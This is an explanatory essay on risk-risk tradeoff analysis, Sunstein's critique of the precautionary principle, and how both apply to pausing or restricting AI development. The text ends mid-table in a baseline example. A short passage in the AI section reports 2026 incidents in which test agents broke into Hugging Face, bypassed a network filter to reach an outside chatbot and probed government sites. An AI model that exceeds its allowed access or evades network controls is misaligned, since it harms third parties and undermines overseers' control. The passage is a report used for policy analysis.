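# Risk-risk tradeoff analysis and the harms of restricting AI

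## What risk-risk tradeoff analysis is

Risk-risk tradeoff analysis is a risk analysis method for judging protective measures. Analysts assume that a measure that lowers one danger may well raise another, so they compare the two before recommending anything. They have used the method mostly on health, safety and environmental rules, such as car safety standards, pesticide bans, drinking-water treatment and the clean-up of waste sites. They can also apply it to restrictions on artificial intelligence, which are protective measures too.

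The target risk is the risk a measure is meant to reduce, and a countervailing risk is one the measure creates or increases. When someone takes aspirin for a headache, the headache is the target risk, and the countervailing risks include an upset stomach and, in rare cases, Reye's syndrome, a dangerous childhood illness. The legal scholar Wiener (1998), in *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management*, models the subject on medicine, where doctors call an injury caused by care "iatrogenic". He draws on the Harvard Medical Practice Study, which reviewed more than 30,000 hospital records in New York State and found that treatment had injured the patient in 3.7% of hospital stays and that 14% of those injuries ended in death. Surgeons who know this still operate, but they weigh the danger of the illness against the danger of the treatment, and Wiener wants regulators to do the same.

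A countervailing risk is different from a cost. Poorer households have shorter lives, and some economists have used this to estimate how many deaths an expensive rule causes through lost income, a technique called health-health analysis. Wiener treats this as separate from risk-risk tradeoff analysis. Lost income is a problem of scarce resources, like a hospital's choice of which patients to see first, whereas a countervailing risk would arise even if the measure were free, just as an unlimited supply of free medicine would still harm some of the people who took it. One of his examples is ozone in city air, which damages lungs but also screens out some ultraviolet light. Cleaner air therefore lets through more of the radiation that causes cancer, however much the clean-up costs. The distinction also helps analysts avoid counting a rule's expense twice, once as a cost and again as deaths from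 poverty.

Wiener (2020), in *Learning to Manage the Multirisk World*, traces the idea behind risk-risk tradeoff analysis to Hippocrates and to Benjamin Franklin's 1772 advice to weigh the good and the harm of each decision. Wiener (2014), in *Learning from Research about Risk Regulation*, begins the history of the analysis as a tool for regulators with "Risks of Risk Decisions", a 1980 article by Chauncey Starr and Chris Whipple. Lester Lave's 1981 book *The Strategy of Social Regulation* then catalogued types of tradeoff. The standard vocabulary dates from Graham and Wiener (1995), *Risk vs. Risk*, a volume of case studies on subjects including estrogen therapy, elderly drivers and climate policy. Cass Sunstein, who later used the same argument against the precautionary principle, wrote its foreword. President Clinton's 1993 order on regulatory review, parts of which Wiener helped to draft,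 had already directed agencies to count a proposed rule's adverse effects on health, safety and the environment along with its benefits.

### Four kinds of countervailing risk

Graham and Wiener classify countervailing risks by whether the new risk is of the same type as the target risk and whether it falls on the same people. They name each of the four combinations.

| | Same people | Other people |
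|---|---|---|
| **Same risk** | Risk offset: child-resistant caps make parents less careful with medicines, and accidental poisonings go up | Risk transfer: equipment that cuts the public's radiation dose from a nuclear plant exposes the workers who install and monitor it |
| **Different risk** | Risk substitution: a fire retardant in children's pajamas prevents burns and may cause cancer | Risk transformation: owners reinforce old masonry so that bricks do not fall on passers-by, and builders fall from the scaffolding |

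All four cases come from *Redistributing Risk* (Whipple 1985), which appeared ten years before the typology and does not sort them this way. They are not equally well supported. The economist Kip Viscusi found an apparent correlation between safety caps and poisonings, and guessed that carelessness was the reason. According to Whipple, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission rushed through a pajama rule in the early 1970s under which manufacturers used a chemical called TRIS, and about five years passed before anyone worried about children absorbing it through the skin. The scaffolding case is plausible but only a supposition. The reactor case has the best numbers. Jacques Lombard and Francis Fagnani compared nine systems for controlling the liquid and gas that French nuclear plants release in normal operation. In eight of the nine, the extra radiation dose to workers was larger than the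 dose the system spared the public, and in two it was 400 times as large.

Even there, Whipple does not conclude that the equipment was a mistake. Unlike the plant's neighbours, workers know about their exposure, agree to it and are paid for it, and a society may reasonably prefer that the risk fall on people who have accepted it. He objects to making that choice without noticing.

A single measure can produce several kinds of countervailing risk at once. The book's example, summarised in Esty's 1996 review *What's the Risk in Risk?*, is American fuel-economy standards. Cars that use less fuel are cheaper to run, so people drive more. The standards also raise the price of new cars, so people keep their old, less efficient ones for longer. Both effects are offsets, because they bring back some of the fuel use and pollution that the rule was supposed to remove. Manufacturers also met the standards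 by making cars smaller, and people in smaller cars are more likely to die in a crash. An analyst would call this a substitution if they see the standards as protecting motorists, and a transformation if they see them as protecting everybody who breathes the air.

### Airbags and the risk protection frontier

Where that line goes matters a good deal in Wiener's best-known case, airbags. An airbag that inflates hard enough to stop a man not wearing a seat belt can kill a child sitting in front of it. At the start of 1997, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration published its count of lives saved and lost since carmakers introduced airbags in the 1980s. Driver-side bags had saved 1,500 lives and killed 19 drivers, while passenger-side bags had saved 164 lives and killed 32 children.

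On the driver's side this is an offset, since the people saved and the people killed are both drivers, at a ratio of about 79 to 1. On the passenger's side the ratio is only about 5 to 1, and the risk has moved from adults to children, which makes it a transfer. Treating front-seat passengers as one group gives a net saving of 132 lives but hides the harm to children. Graham and colleagues calculated, in a study that Wiener cites, that a passenger-side airbag raised a front-seat child's risk of dying by between 21% and 88%.

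Later figures were similar. By November 1997 the passenger-side count stood at 332 saved and 52 killed, and 49 of the dead were children, 12 of them babies in rear-facing seats placed in the front against the product warnings. Wiener adds that the comparison looks worse in years of life, because a child who dies loses more years than an adult does. He does not quantify this, but if each adult saved had 40 years left and each child killed had 70, the January figures come to 6,560 years gained against 2,240 lost, a ratio of roughly 3 to 1 instead of 5 to 1. The passenger-side bag still has a net benefit by this measure. Neither ratio settles whether it is fair that the bags killed children, who had no choice, while saving adults, many of whom had chosen not to buckle up.

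Wiener and Graham adapted a diagram from economics for choices of this sort. Economists draw a production possibility frontier, a curve showing the combinations of two goods that a society can make if it uses its resources efficiently. Replacing the two goods with protection against two risks turns the curve into a risk protection frontier. In the airbag case, the vertical axis shows protection of adults in crashes (the target risk), and the horizontal axis shows protection of children against the bag (the countervailing risk). The full-power bag is at the upper left. If engineers reduce its force, fewer children die but fewer adults survive, which is a move down and to the right along the curve. Any move along the curve gains protection against one risk by giving up protection against the other, so someone has to decide how much of one is worth how much of the other.

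A move outward to a higher curve can lower both the target risk and the countervailing risk. Wiener's example is a "smart" airbag that senses the speed of the collision, whether the passenger is wearing a belt, or how tall the passenger is, and inflates accordingly, so it saves more adults and kills fewer children. He and Graham call such an option risk-superior.

In 1998, Wiener wrote that a rule keeping children out of the front seat, like weaker airbags, might make sense in the short term but was unlikely to be the best long-term answer. Looking back in 2020, he credited smarter airbags and the rear-seat requirement together with overcoming the tradeoff. The requirement worked because children are safer in the back even when airbag deaths are excluded. Part of the risk-superior option was therefore a seating rule that required no new technology.

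Moving the curve outward costs money, and tradeoffs remain on the new curve. In the 1970s General Motors sold some cars with a two-stage airbag that inflated more gently at low speed, but it had stopped offering it by the late 1990s. The surgeon Joseph Lister reported in 1870 that deaths from infection after amputation in one hospital had fallen from 45% to 15% after he introduced antiseptics. But the antiseptics also burned patients' tissue, and Lister spent two decades looking for gentler ones before surgeons switched to sterilising their instruments with heat.

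### How much countervailing risk to accept

Wiener proposes choosing the measure with the largest ΔTR − ΔCR, where ΔTR is the reduction in target risk and ΔCR is the increase in countervailing risk. Invented figures for three versions of a safety rule show how this differs from the more familiar maxims.

| Version | Deaths prevented (ΔTR) | Deaths caused (ΔCR) | ΔTR − ΔCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 100 | 30 | 70 |
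| Moderate | 80 | 5 | 75 |
| Mild | 20 | 0 | 20 |

"Do no harm", taken literally, allows only the mild version, under which 55 more people die on balance than under the moderate one. "Ignore side effects" leads to the strict version, because it prevents the most deaths from the target risk. A third maxim, that a rule should do more good than harm, allows all three versions and so doesn't help in choosing among them. Wiener's rule leads to the moderate version.

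He then includes the measure's cost, since money spent on one protection cannot go to another. Suppose the moderate version uses resources that would save 78 people if a government spent them elsewhere. It looks just worthwhile if we count only the 80 deaths it prevents. But it also causes five deaths, so it saves 75 people on balance, fewer than the 78 the government could have saved elsewhere. A countervailing risk can therefore reverse a decision even when it is far smaller than the target risk. By 2014 Wiener had added a term for side benefits, the unintended reductions in other risks, so the full sum is ΔTR − ΔCR + side benefits − cost.

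The subtraction is a simplification, as Wiener says, because risks differ in kind and nobody knows their exact size. It also goes wrong if the analyst holds the two sides to different standards of evidence. Agencies have often used deliberately pessimistic assumptions as a precaution when estimating target risks, while ignoring countervailing risks until someone proved them beyond dispute. If a stricter rule causes larger side effects, pessimism about only the target risk can leave the public with more risk overall.

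Analysis is expensive, and some scholars have taken that as a reason to leave side effects alone. The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in 1959 that administrators should "muddle through", deliberately neglecting important consequences because no one can trace them all, and trusting other agencies to look after the neglected interests. Wiener thinks this trust is misplaced, since many interests have no agency to protect them. But he accepts that study takes time and money, and that the target risk continues to do damage in the meantime. (Where the law keeps a product off the market until an agency has finished studying it, as with new drugs, delay instead leaves the public without something useful.) His fuller rule is to minimise the sum of the time and money spent studying side effects and the harm from errors made by not studying them. Under this rule, an analyst should go on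 to the next side effect as long as the likely improvement in the decision is worth more than the effort.

This is hard to do in practice. Deciding whether a side effect deserves study requires knowing roughly how large it is, which already takes some study. The analyst cannot assume that remote effects are small, because in a complex system the fifth consequence may outweigh the first. Deciding how much to deliberate also takes deliberation, and so on without end. Wiener concedes that the problem has no exact solution. He suggests that agencies roughly guess what a fuller study would find and later check how good the guesses were, and that governments give such decisions to institutions that can examine side effects cheaply, though he admits that examples of such institutions are hard to find.

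### Why regulators miss side effects

Wiener remarks that a person who felt the full consequences of both risks would probably strike a sensible balance. Regulators are seldom in that position. Each American agency is responsible for a limited area, under statutes written by congressional committees with limited areas of their own. The Environmental Protection Agency worries about people inhaling asbestos fibres. Asbestos also made very good brake linings, but highway deaths are another agency's responsibility. This division of labour exists because specialists can study one problem in depth at lower cost, but it gives them no incentive to consider consequences outside their area.

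Even a single agency can assess substitutes one at a time. Whipple gives the example of artificial sweeteners. Animal tests seemed to show that saccharin was more dangerous than cyclamate, so Canada banned saccharin and kept cyclamate. The United States did the reverse, and Whipple suggests this may be because its regulators considered the two substances separately, several years apart.

Some of the people who bear the side effect have no say in the decision, which Graham and Wiener call an "omitted voice". Examples are children in the front seat and a town that ends up with an incinerator because a better-organised town refused it. Similarly, the Harvard study of hospitals found, after allowing for other factors, higher rates of injury among older patients, among the uninsured and in hospitals in poor minority neighbourhoods.

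Mental shortcuts also skew which risks get attention. People respond to what is recent and easy to picture, so the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill provoked a much stronger reaction than the steady, well-documented harm from burning coal. In a subtler example from Whipple, nobody would ban seat belts for occasionally trapping a driver in a burning car, because everyone can imagine a crash without one. But when the US Food and Drug Administration proposed banning sodium nitrite, a meat preservative, the early debate focused on weak evidence that it caused cancer and barely touched on botulism, the deadly food poisoning it prevents. Botulism no longer frightened people, partly because nitrite had been preventing it.

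Narrow mandates do not explain the airbag deaths very well, because one agency was responsible for the safety of both adults and children. Wiener acknowledged in his 2014 lecture that some tradeoffs arise within a single agency's territory, and attributed them to the burden of deliberation and to hasty rule-making, especially after a crisis. All these explanations rest on case studies and on the comparison with medicine, where the evidence is better. The Harvard researchers judged that 72.3% of the injuries they found were not due to a physician's error, which is why Wiener looks for the cause in institutions rather than careless individuals. No one had studied the results of regulation in the same way. In 1998 he described his own opening list of examples as conjectural and asked for such a study, and in 2014 he still listed it as needed.

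As a remedy, Graham and Wiener urged officials at every level to "treat the whole patient". Esty, a former official of the Environmental Protection Agency, accepted their diagnosis but found this advice too abstract to be useful. He preferred a proposal by Stephen Breyer, then a judge, for a small group of experts with authority across agencies. In 2020, Wiener described the advice more practically, saying that regulators should set out the likely consequences of each option, compare them with the aim of reducing overall risk, and then look for a risk-superior move.

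None of this is a case against regulation, as Wiener stresses. He considers it almost certain that three decades of risk regulation had done more good than harm overall, though he grants that the claim is hard to test because data are thin and it is difficult to model what would have happened otherwise. He also warns that people exaggerate some of the tradeoffs they allege. Whipple is harder on regulators but still thinks that many safety measures, if not most, work without noticeably shifting risk, and scholars still disagree about how common real tradeoffs are. The chapters of *Risk vs. Risk* support both sides. Paul Anderson and Wiener found that the cancer risk from contaminants in fish is tiny compared with the heart disease that people can avoid by eating fish instead of fattier food. Susan Putnam and Wiener found that putting less chlorine in drinking water would prevent some cancers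 but allow enough waterborne disease to far outweigh that benefit.

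## Sunstein's case against the precautionary principle, and the replies

Cass Sunstein argued against the precautionary principle, a family of rules that call for protection before anyone has proved harm. He built his argument from cases like chlorine in drinking water, where adding more and adding less can both look cautious, so it is unclear how regulators should err on the side of safety. *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002) gives a short version of the argument, and *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) gives the full one. He returned to it in a 2005 book, *Laws of Fear*.

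Versions of the precautionary principle differ greatly in strength. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, a weak version, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty was no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. A meeting of scientists, officials, lawyers and activists issued a stronger version, the Wingspread statement, in 1998. It covers any threat of harm to health or the environment, omits the cost condition, and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. In 2002 Brent Blackwelder, the president of Friends of the Earth, asked the US Senate for a still stronger version. He wanted governments to stop an activity when science was uncertain about its risk of significant damage, until evidence showed that the damage would not occur.

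Sunstein argues against a strong version of the precautionary principle and does not object to the weak ones. Under the strong version, governments must regulate whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and regulation is expensive. To keep this from being absurd, he adds that the risk must be scientifically plausible, but he requires very little evidence of plausibility.

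### The paralysis argument

The argument runs as follows.

1. The strong principle forbids any step that has a plausible chance of harming health, safety or the environment.
2. Leaving a risky activity alone has such a chance.
3. Regulating the activity has such a chance too.
4. So does every measure in between.
5. The principle therefore forbids every option, including doing nothing, and guides no one.

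In *Precautions & nature* (2008), Sunstein made the same point more bluntly, calling the strong principle incoherent because it condemns the steps it requires.

The argument depends mostly on step 3, which Sunstein supports in several ways. A regulation can take away something that would have saved lives. Strict testing of new medicines protects patients from bad drugs but also delays good ones, an effect known as the drug lag. A regulation can also push people towards a substitute with its own risks. A country that bans nuclear power will probably burn more coal. After the US Environmental Protection Agency banned most asbestos products in 1989, a federal appeals court objected that many of the likely replacements were known carcinogens.

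Sunstein also counts the deaths that may follow when an expensive rule makes people poorer, which Wiener keeps out of risk-risk analysis. For example, the Clinton administration wanted to lower the limit on arsenic in drinking water from 50 parts per billion to 10, at a cost of more than $200 million a year. Estimates of the lives this would save ran from five to 112 a year. Sunstein cites estimates that one person dies for every $7 million, $15 million or $50 million spent on regulation. At $7 million per death, the arsenic rule would cause about 29 deaths a year, and at $50 million, four. The net effect could therefore be anywhere from more than 100 lives saved a year to more than 20 lost.

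Sunstein does not endorse any of these figures, and economists dispute the link between regulatory spending and deaths. But his argument holds if such spending might cause deaths, because the strong principle applies to possible harms. The head of the EPA had also warned that the cost of removing arsenic had forced some water companies to close, leaving people to dig wells with even worse water.

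If Sunstein is right, no country can be cautious about everything. Europe has been stricter than the United States about hormones in beef, and the United States has been stricter about mad cow disease in beef and blood donations. Each has chosen which risks to be cautious about, and neither could have based that choice on the precautionary principle.

### Why the principle still seems to work

Sunstein argues that the precautionary principle gives no guidance, and that many people find it useful because they apply it to some of the risks and overlook the rest. He describes five habits of thought that determine which risks they overlook.

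Loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one enjoys an equal gain, is the habit most relevant to forgone benefits. In experiments, people who had just received a coffee mug or a chocolate bar valued it far more than people who had not. The harms of a new technology look like losses, while the benefits a ban prevents are only gains that nobody has had yet.

This often goes with a belief that nature is benign. Most people think natural chemicals are safer than synthetic ones, but when Nancy Kraus and colleagues surveyed toxicologists, 85% disagreed. Another habit is availability, the mental shortcut behind the reactions to the *Exxon Valdez* and botulism. People rush to buy earthquake insurance after an earthquake, and fewer buy it as the memory fades.

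People who show probability neglect barely consider how likely a harm is. Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people how much they would pay to avoid an experiment with some chance of a $20 penalty. The median answer was $1 when the chance was 1% and $18 when it was 99%. For a short, painful electric shock, the median was $7 at 1% and $10 at 99%.

The last habit is system neglect, a failure to see how a change in one part of a system affects the rest. The psychologist Dietrich Dörner asked people to improve life in a computer-simulated region with problems such as poverty, sick cattle and a shortage of water. Many of them, including some highly educated people, caused disasters, for instance by adding cattle without foreseeing overgrazing. The players who did well tended to take small, reversible steps or to look at all the effects together. Opinion polls show a similar neglect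 of tradeoffs. In the late 1990s, 59% of Americans supported the Kyoto treaty on global warming, but only 11% would have supported it if it cost the average household $100 a month or more.

These findings explain why people are selectively cautious, but they do not show that the caution is misplaced in any particular case. Most of the evidence comes from people answering questions or playing a game, not from agencies writing rules. Sunstein concedes that people also tend to be too optimistic, and that officials may neglect harms that will appear only after many years. He accepts that the principle can do some good by correcting for these tendencies.

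### Replies to the argument

Most critics start with step 1, because hardly anyone wants a rule against every possible harm. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Precautionary Principles*, Alan Randall objected that most versions of the principle apply only to severe dangers, and that the dangers of acting and not acting are seldom equal. With a threshold of harm, the principle no longer rules out both options when only one could lead to a catastrophe. Sunstein had anticipated part of this objection. He allowed that someone might invoke the principle against global warming because warming is far more dangerous than cutting emissions, but he thought that this person was already weighing risks and so had abandoned the strong principle.

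Sunstein is only partly right that the precautionary principle leads to paralysis. Regulators who use a threshold ask whether an option could cause a catastrophe, which they can do without estimating its benefits. They get stuck only when both options cross the threshold. This may happen with nuclear power, if a reactor accident and the extra warming from coal both count as catastrophes.

Stephen Gardiner's version, which he published in 2006, has more conditions. He begins with maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Used on its own, maximin can be foolish. Suppose one option yields 7 or 6 depending on how things turn out, and another yields 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first, because 6 is better than 5. But if the better outcome has a 99% chance in each case, the first option is worth 6.99 on average and the second 14.9. Gardiner therefore limits the rule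 to cases where:

- decision-makers have no reliable probabilities;
- they care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees;
- the other options could turn out unacceptably badly;
- the bad outcomes are realistic.

His everyday example is buying insurance. But the condition about gains excludes many cases. Patients waiting for a medicine care very much about what it might add to their lives, so this version does not support strict drug testing.

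Sunstein had already argued that agencies using maximin would spend too much on the hazards they understood least, and that gathering information is sometimes better than preparing for the worst case. Gardiner's requirement that outcomes be realistic only partly answers the first objection, because a poorly understood hazard may still be realistic.

Even people who use explicit rules can disagree about which option is cautious. Sven Ove Hansson imagines a lake that seems to be dying for reasons no one understands. Adding a chemical, iron acetate, might save the lake, might make no difference because the lake will recover anyway, or might fail. In every case the chemical does some harm to animals that drink the water. If the death of the lake counts as −12 and the harm to animals as −5, the worst result of treating the lake is −17 and the worst result of leaving it is −12. Maximin, the rule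 of choosing the option whose worst result is least bad, therefore means leaving the lake untreated. But someone who leaves the lake when treatment would have saved it ends up 7 points worse off than necessary, while someone who treats it needlessly ends up only 5 points worse off. Minimising the largest possible regret therefore means treating the lake. Hansson considers maximin the precautionary rule here, while the economists Chisholm and Clarke prefer the regret rule because it gives some weight to forgone benefits.

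Another reply concerns what counts as harm in step 3. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an argument by Stephen John that a government's duty not to harm its population is stronger than its duty to do good. If so, the benefits a regulation prevents should count for less than the injuries it avoids. This argument does not cover harm from substitutes, because a government that drives people to contaminated wells has contributed to their poisoning. It is also doubtful in the case of the drug lag, because a government that forbids the sale of a useful medicine has done more than fail to help.

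Drug licensing is also a problem for step 5. *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, describes how American regulators approve a new drug only after extensive tests, with the developer having to show that it is safe. This is close to the strong principle, yet it does not paralyse officials, because the burden of proof falls on the company selling the drug and not on the agency keeping it off the market. Sunstein would call this a case of wearing blinders, since nobody asks the agency to prove that delay is safe. He may be right that the rule leads to deaths, but officials can still follow it. Whether licensing does more harm than good depends on how many people die because of delays and how many would die from unsafe drugs without it.

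Supporters of precaution also point to cases where governments responded too late to real dangers. Poul Harremoës and colleagues collected such cases, including asbestos and sulphur dioxide, in a volume subtitled *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*. The cases show that inaction can do great harm. But the editors were looking for late responses, so the collection cannot show how often governments made the opposite mistake.

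Others defend the principle as a protection for the poor, who often suffer most from environmental damage. Sunstein answers with the example of aflatoxin, a carcinogen that can contaminate nuts and cereals. Strict European limits on it were projected to prevent one death a year in the European Union, where 33,000 people a year died of liver cancer. World Bank economists estimated that the limits would cut African exports of cereals, dried fruits and nuts to the EU by 64%. The limits could be what Graham and Wiener call a risk transformation, in which Europeans' health improves slightly and African farmers fall into poverty.

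None of these replies refutes the claim that regulation can cause harm, and the better versions of the principle account for it. David Resnik's version calls for reasonable measures against plausible and serious threats, and his tests of a reasonable measure include whether it is proportionate to the threat and consistently applied. A consistent regulator who acts on one plausible threat should take an equally plausible threat from the remedy just as seriously. Randall likewise accepts that a precaution should not raise the overall level of threat. The paralysis argument therefore defeats the strong principle as Sunstein defines it, but not versions with a threshold of harm or a rule about who must prove what.

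Sunstein thinks a principle amended this way comes to resemble ordinary weighing of costs and benefits. His only substitute in 2003 was to ask regulators to look at all the effects of a decision, though he later proposed a separate principle for catastrophic harm. Resnik points out that people weighing costs and benefits may be unsure how to measure the things they value, or how to compare money with species or lives. Hansson objects that adding up costs and benefits ignores who bears them and whether those people consented.

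Sunstein's argument does not apply to the weak versions of the principle. He calls them a truism, useful mainly against people who demand certainty before acting. The philosopher Daniel Steel replies that a weak version still has consequences, because it rules out any decision method that leads to inaction whenever knowledge is incomplete. If cost-benefit analysis needs numerical probabilities and nobody has them, regulators must use something else. Not everyone accepts the truism, either. Sunstein cites a poll in which nearly a fifth of Americans wanted no costly steps against global warming until they were sure it was a problem.

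### The same dispute over AI

In 2019 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), another Washington think tank, published a report by Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin on ten ways the precautionary principle holds back AI. They argued that speculative worries should not block concrete benefits, and asked governments to adopt an "innovation principle" instead. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) cites their warning alongside a similar argument by the legal scholar John McGinnis, who argues that AI is certain to bring large benefits, while there is no consensus that it threatens human existence.

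This position borrows from Sunstein but reaches a conclusion his argument does not support. If regulation and inaction both carry risks, neither can be the default. A rule that lets every technology go ahead unless someone proves serious harm ignores the risks of inaction, just as the strong precautionary principle ignores the risks of regulation. In 2003 Sunstein rejected a rule of this kind, the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky's proposal to replace precaution with "resilience". Wildavsky argued that nature and society can absorb severe shocks. Sunstein answered that some systems can and many cannot, so whether resilience is enough depends on the facts. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* quotes the view that regulators should postpone rules on existential threats until they know more. That view conflicts even with the weak principle, unless the objection is that the rules would cost too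 much.

AEI made a narrower case in 2024. It mentioned the criticism that the precautionary principle lacks a sound logical foundation, but it mainly objected that the EU's AI Act had grown out of methods designed for an earlier kind of AI, which it thought suited large language models badly. It preferred rules for specific applications. Someone who accepts a weak version of the principle could agree, because the disagreement is about which precautions to take.

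On the other side, *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) criticises the American government's 2025 AI Action Plan, which called for removing "onerous regulation". It calls the choice between regulation and innovation a false one, because a lack of rules has led to severe harm in other industries. One of those industries is medicines, where Sunstein found his clearest example of a harmful delay, so the comparison supports both sides.

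*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) responds to the cost-benefit objection by arguing that, in complex systems, the harm from delay often multiplies while the cost of acting early only adds up. If a harm doubles every month, waiting six months makes it 64 times as large, whereas a safeguard with a fixed monthly cost is only six times as expensive over six months as over one. Cost-benefit analysis would then favour early action. But the argument depends on whether harms from AI grow in this way, and the benefits that a restriction delays might compound too.

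### Counting both kinds of error

The weak precautionary principle and a weak innovation principle are compatible when regulators count both the harm of wrongly allowing a technology and the harm of wrongly restricting it. In 2013 a group of industrial companies began to promote an innovation principle in the EU, asking its institutions to assess how each proposal would affect innovation. On a modest reading, they were asking regulators to include forgone benefits in the calculation. Signal detection theory, a branch of statistics for decisions based on noisy evidence, shows how to do this calculation.

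Suppose a regulator must decide whether to suspend an AI tool that sorts hospital patients by urgency, and thinks there is a 10% chance that the tool is harmful. A safety test gives a harmless tool an average score of 0 and a harmful one an average score of 1. Scores vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 1, so one test result does not reveal much. The regulator chooses a cutoff and suspends the tool if its score is higher. The cutoff with the lowest expected cost is

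cutoff = d/2 + ln(R)/d

where d is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, here 1, and R compares the expected costs of the two errors:

R = (chance the tool is harmless × cost of wrongly suspending it) ÷ (chance it is harmful × cost of wrongly allowing it)

With invented costs, the rule gives three quite different answers.

| Cost of wrongly suspending | Cost of wrongly allowing | R | Cutoff | Decision |
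|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 1 | 0.5 | Wait for evidence and monitor |
| 10 | 9,000 | 0.01 | −4.1 | Suspend now |
| 1,000 | 90 | 100 | 5.1 | Allow now |

When wrongly allowing the tool causes a loss of 9,000, the cutoff is so low that even a harmless tool would pass only about once in 50,000 tests. The regulator should therefore suspend the tool without waiting for the result, despite the uncertainty, as the weak precautionary principle recommends. When wrongly suspending the tool causes a loss of 1,000, a harmful tool would fail only about once in 50,000 tests, so the regulator should let it go ahead, as a weak innovation principle recommends. In the middle case, the result matters. The test would lead the regulator to suspend 69% of harmful tools and 31% of harmless ones, so it is worth monitoring the tool and looking for better evidence.

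The side effects of suspending the tool can change the decision. Suppose suspension would send patients to a slower service, at a cost of 1,000 whether or not the tool is harmful. That is only a ninth of the target harm. In the "suspend now" case, the cost of a wrongful suspension rises from 10 to 1,010, and the cost of wrongly allowing the tool falls from 9,000 to 8,000, because suspending a harmful tool also does damage. R becomes about 1.1 and the cutoff 0.6, which puts the case back in the middle range, where the decision is to wait for evidence instead of suspending immediately.

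Better tests widen the middle range. If the two average scores were 4 standard deviations apart, the "suspend now" case would have a cutoff of about 0.85, and the regulator could clear 80% of harmless tools while missing fewer than one harmful tool in 1,000. With an uninformative test, the decision depends entirely on whether R is above or below 1. People who distrust the science and disagree about the harms will therefore split between wanting a ban and wanting no restrictions. Regulators can also limit the harm from wrongly allowing a product by trying it on a small scale, as in regulatory sandboxes, where companies test products under supervision for a limited time.

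The calculation works only if the harm from each kind of error is finite. Someone who thinks no benefit could outweigh a certain harm will always reach the same answer, and so will someone who thinks that way about lost innovation. People with opposing interests will also dispute the numbers. General-purpose AI models are especially difficult because nobody can list all their uses in advance, so nobody can work out the harm from each error. The harm also depends on the restriction. Suspending the hospital tool would do different harm if it were a mistake than limiting the tool to a few wards or having a nurse check its decisions, so a regulator has to specify the measure before asking whether caution justifies it.

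## Fixing the comparison and listing the side effects of a restriction

People use the word "pause" for measures that have little in common, so before listing a measure's side effects, an analyst has to specify what it restricts, for how long, who imposes it and on whom, and what would happen without it.

### The options in 2025 and 2026

A restriction can cover a use of AI, the release of a model, a training run or a whole line of research, and each prevents different harms. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 700 agents had joined the attack. A ban on releasing new models would not have prevented the attack, because it happened during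 OpenAI's own testing.

The broadest proposal is a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025). It would have the United States and China lead a coalition to stop work towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The main limit is on the computation used to train a model, measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. The coalition would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, approve and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller ones alone. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so nobody could train another model on that scale, though people could keep using existing ones. The coalition would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer, and require anyone with more than 16 Nvidia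 H100 chips or their equivalent, worth about $500,000 in 2025, to keep them in a monitored facility. The halt would last until developers could build superintelligence safely, which might take decades.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, asked for much less in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), which followed a July letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. He wanted "an extra year or two" and proposed that outside evaluators work inside the companies, that the industry coordinate on the pace of progress, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, who may find problems but do not slow progress by themselves.

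After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI halted one kind of training for two weeks, as it recounts in *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, September 2026), and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. In late September it paused most other work on its most capable models, including any use of them with software tools, until it had better safeguards. Press accounts differ on the reason for the September pause. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, September 2026) points to an agent that had slipped past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (Associated Press, September 2026) points to incidents over the summer. An analyst needs to know which risk a pause targeted to say how much the pause reduced it.

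| Measure | What it restricts | Who imposes it | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty, November 2025 | Large training runs and research towards superintelligence | A coalition of states, on everyone | When superintelligence would be safe to build |
| Amodei's proposal, September 2026 | The pace of the most advanced development | Companies, then governments | After a year or two |
| OpenAI's August pause | One kind of training | OpenAI, on itself | After two weeks |
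| OpenAI's September pause | Most work on its most capable models | OpenAI, on itself | When OpenAI trusts its new safeguards |

The side effects of a restriction depend on its scope and length. A two-week pause at one company needs no inspectors, and nobody would set up a secret laboratory to get around it. A worldwide halt lasting decades needs inspectors and a way to deal with smuggled chips.

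### The baseline

The baseline is what would happen without the restriction, which may be quite different from what is happening on the day it starts. In Circular A-4, its guide to analysing proposed rules, the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) advises federal agencies to compare a rule with their best estimate of how the world would develop without it. If several baselines are reasonable and the choice would change the result, agencies should consider trying more than one. This advice comes from the 2003 version of the circular. OMB (2023) replaced that version in November 2023, but President Trump ordered the office to reinstate it in January 2025.

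Suppose a government is considering a six-month halt to training the most capable AI models. The figures here are invented, and all are in the same unit of harm. Each month of the halt lowers the target risk by 5 units but adds 1 unit of harm through lost benefits. Setting up inspections and disputes with other countries add 6 units in total, however long the halt lasts.

| Baseline | Months the order adds | Reduction in target risk | Countervailing risk | Net effect |
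|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted progress | 6 | 30 | 12 | +18 |
| Developers would have stopped for five months anyway | 1 | 5 | 7 | −2 |

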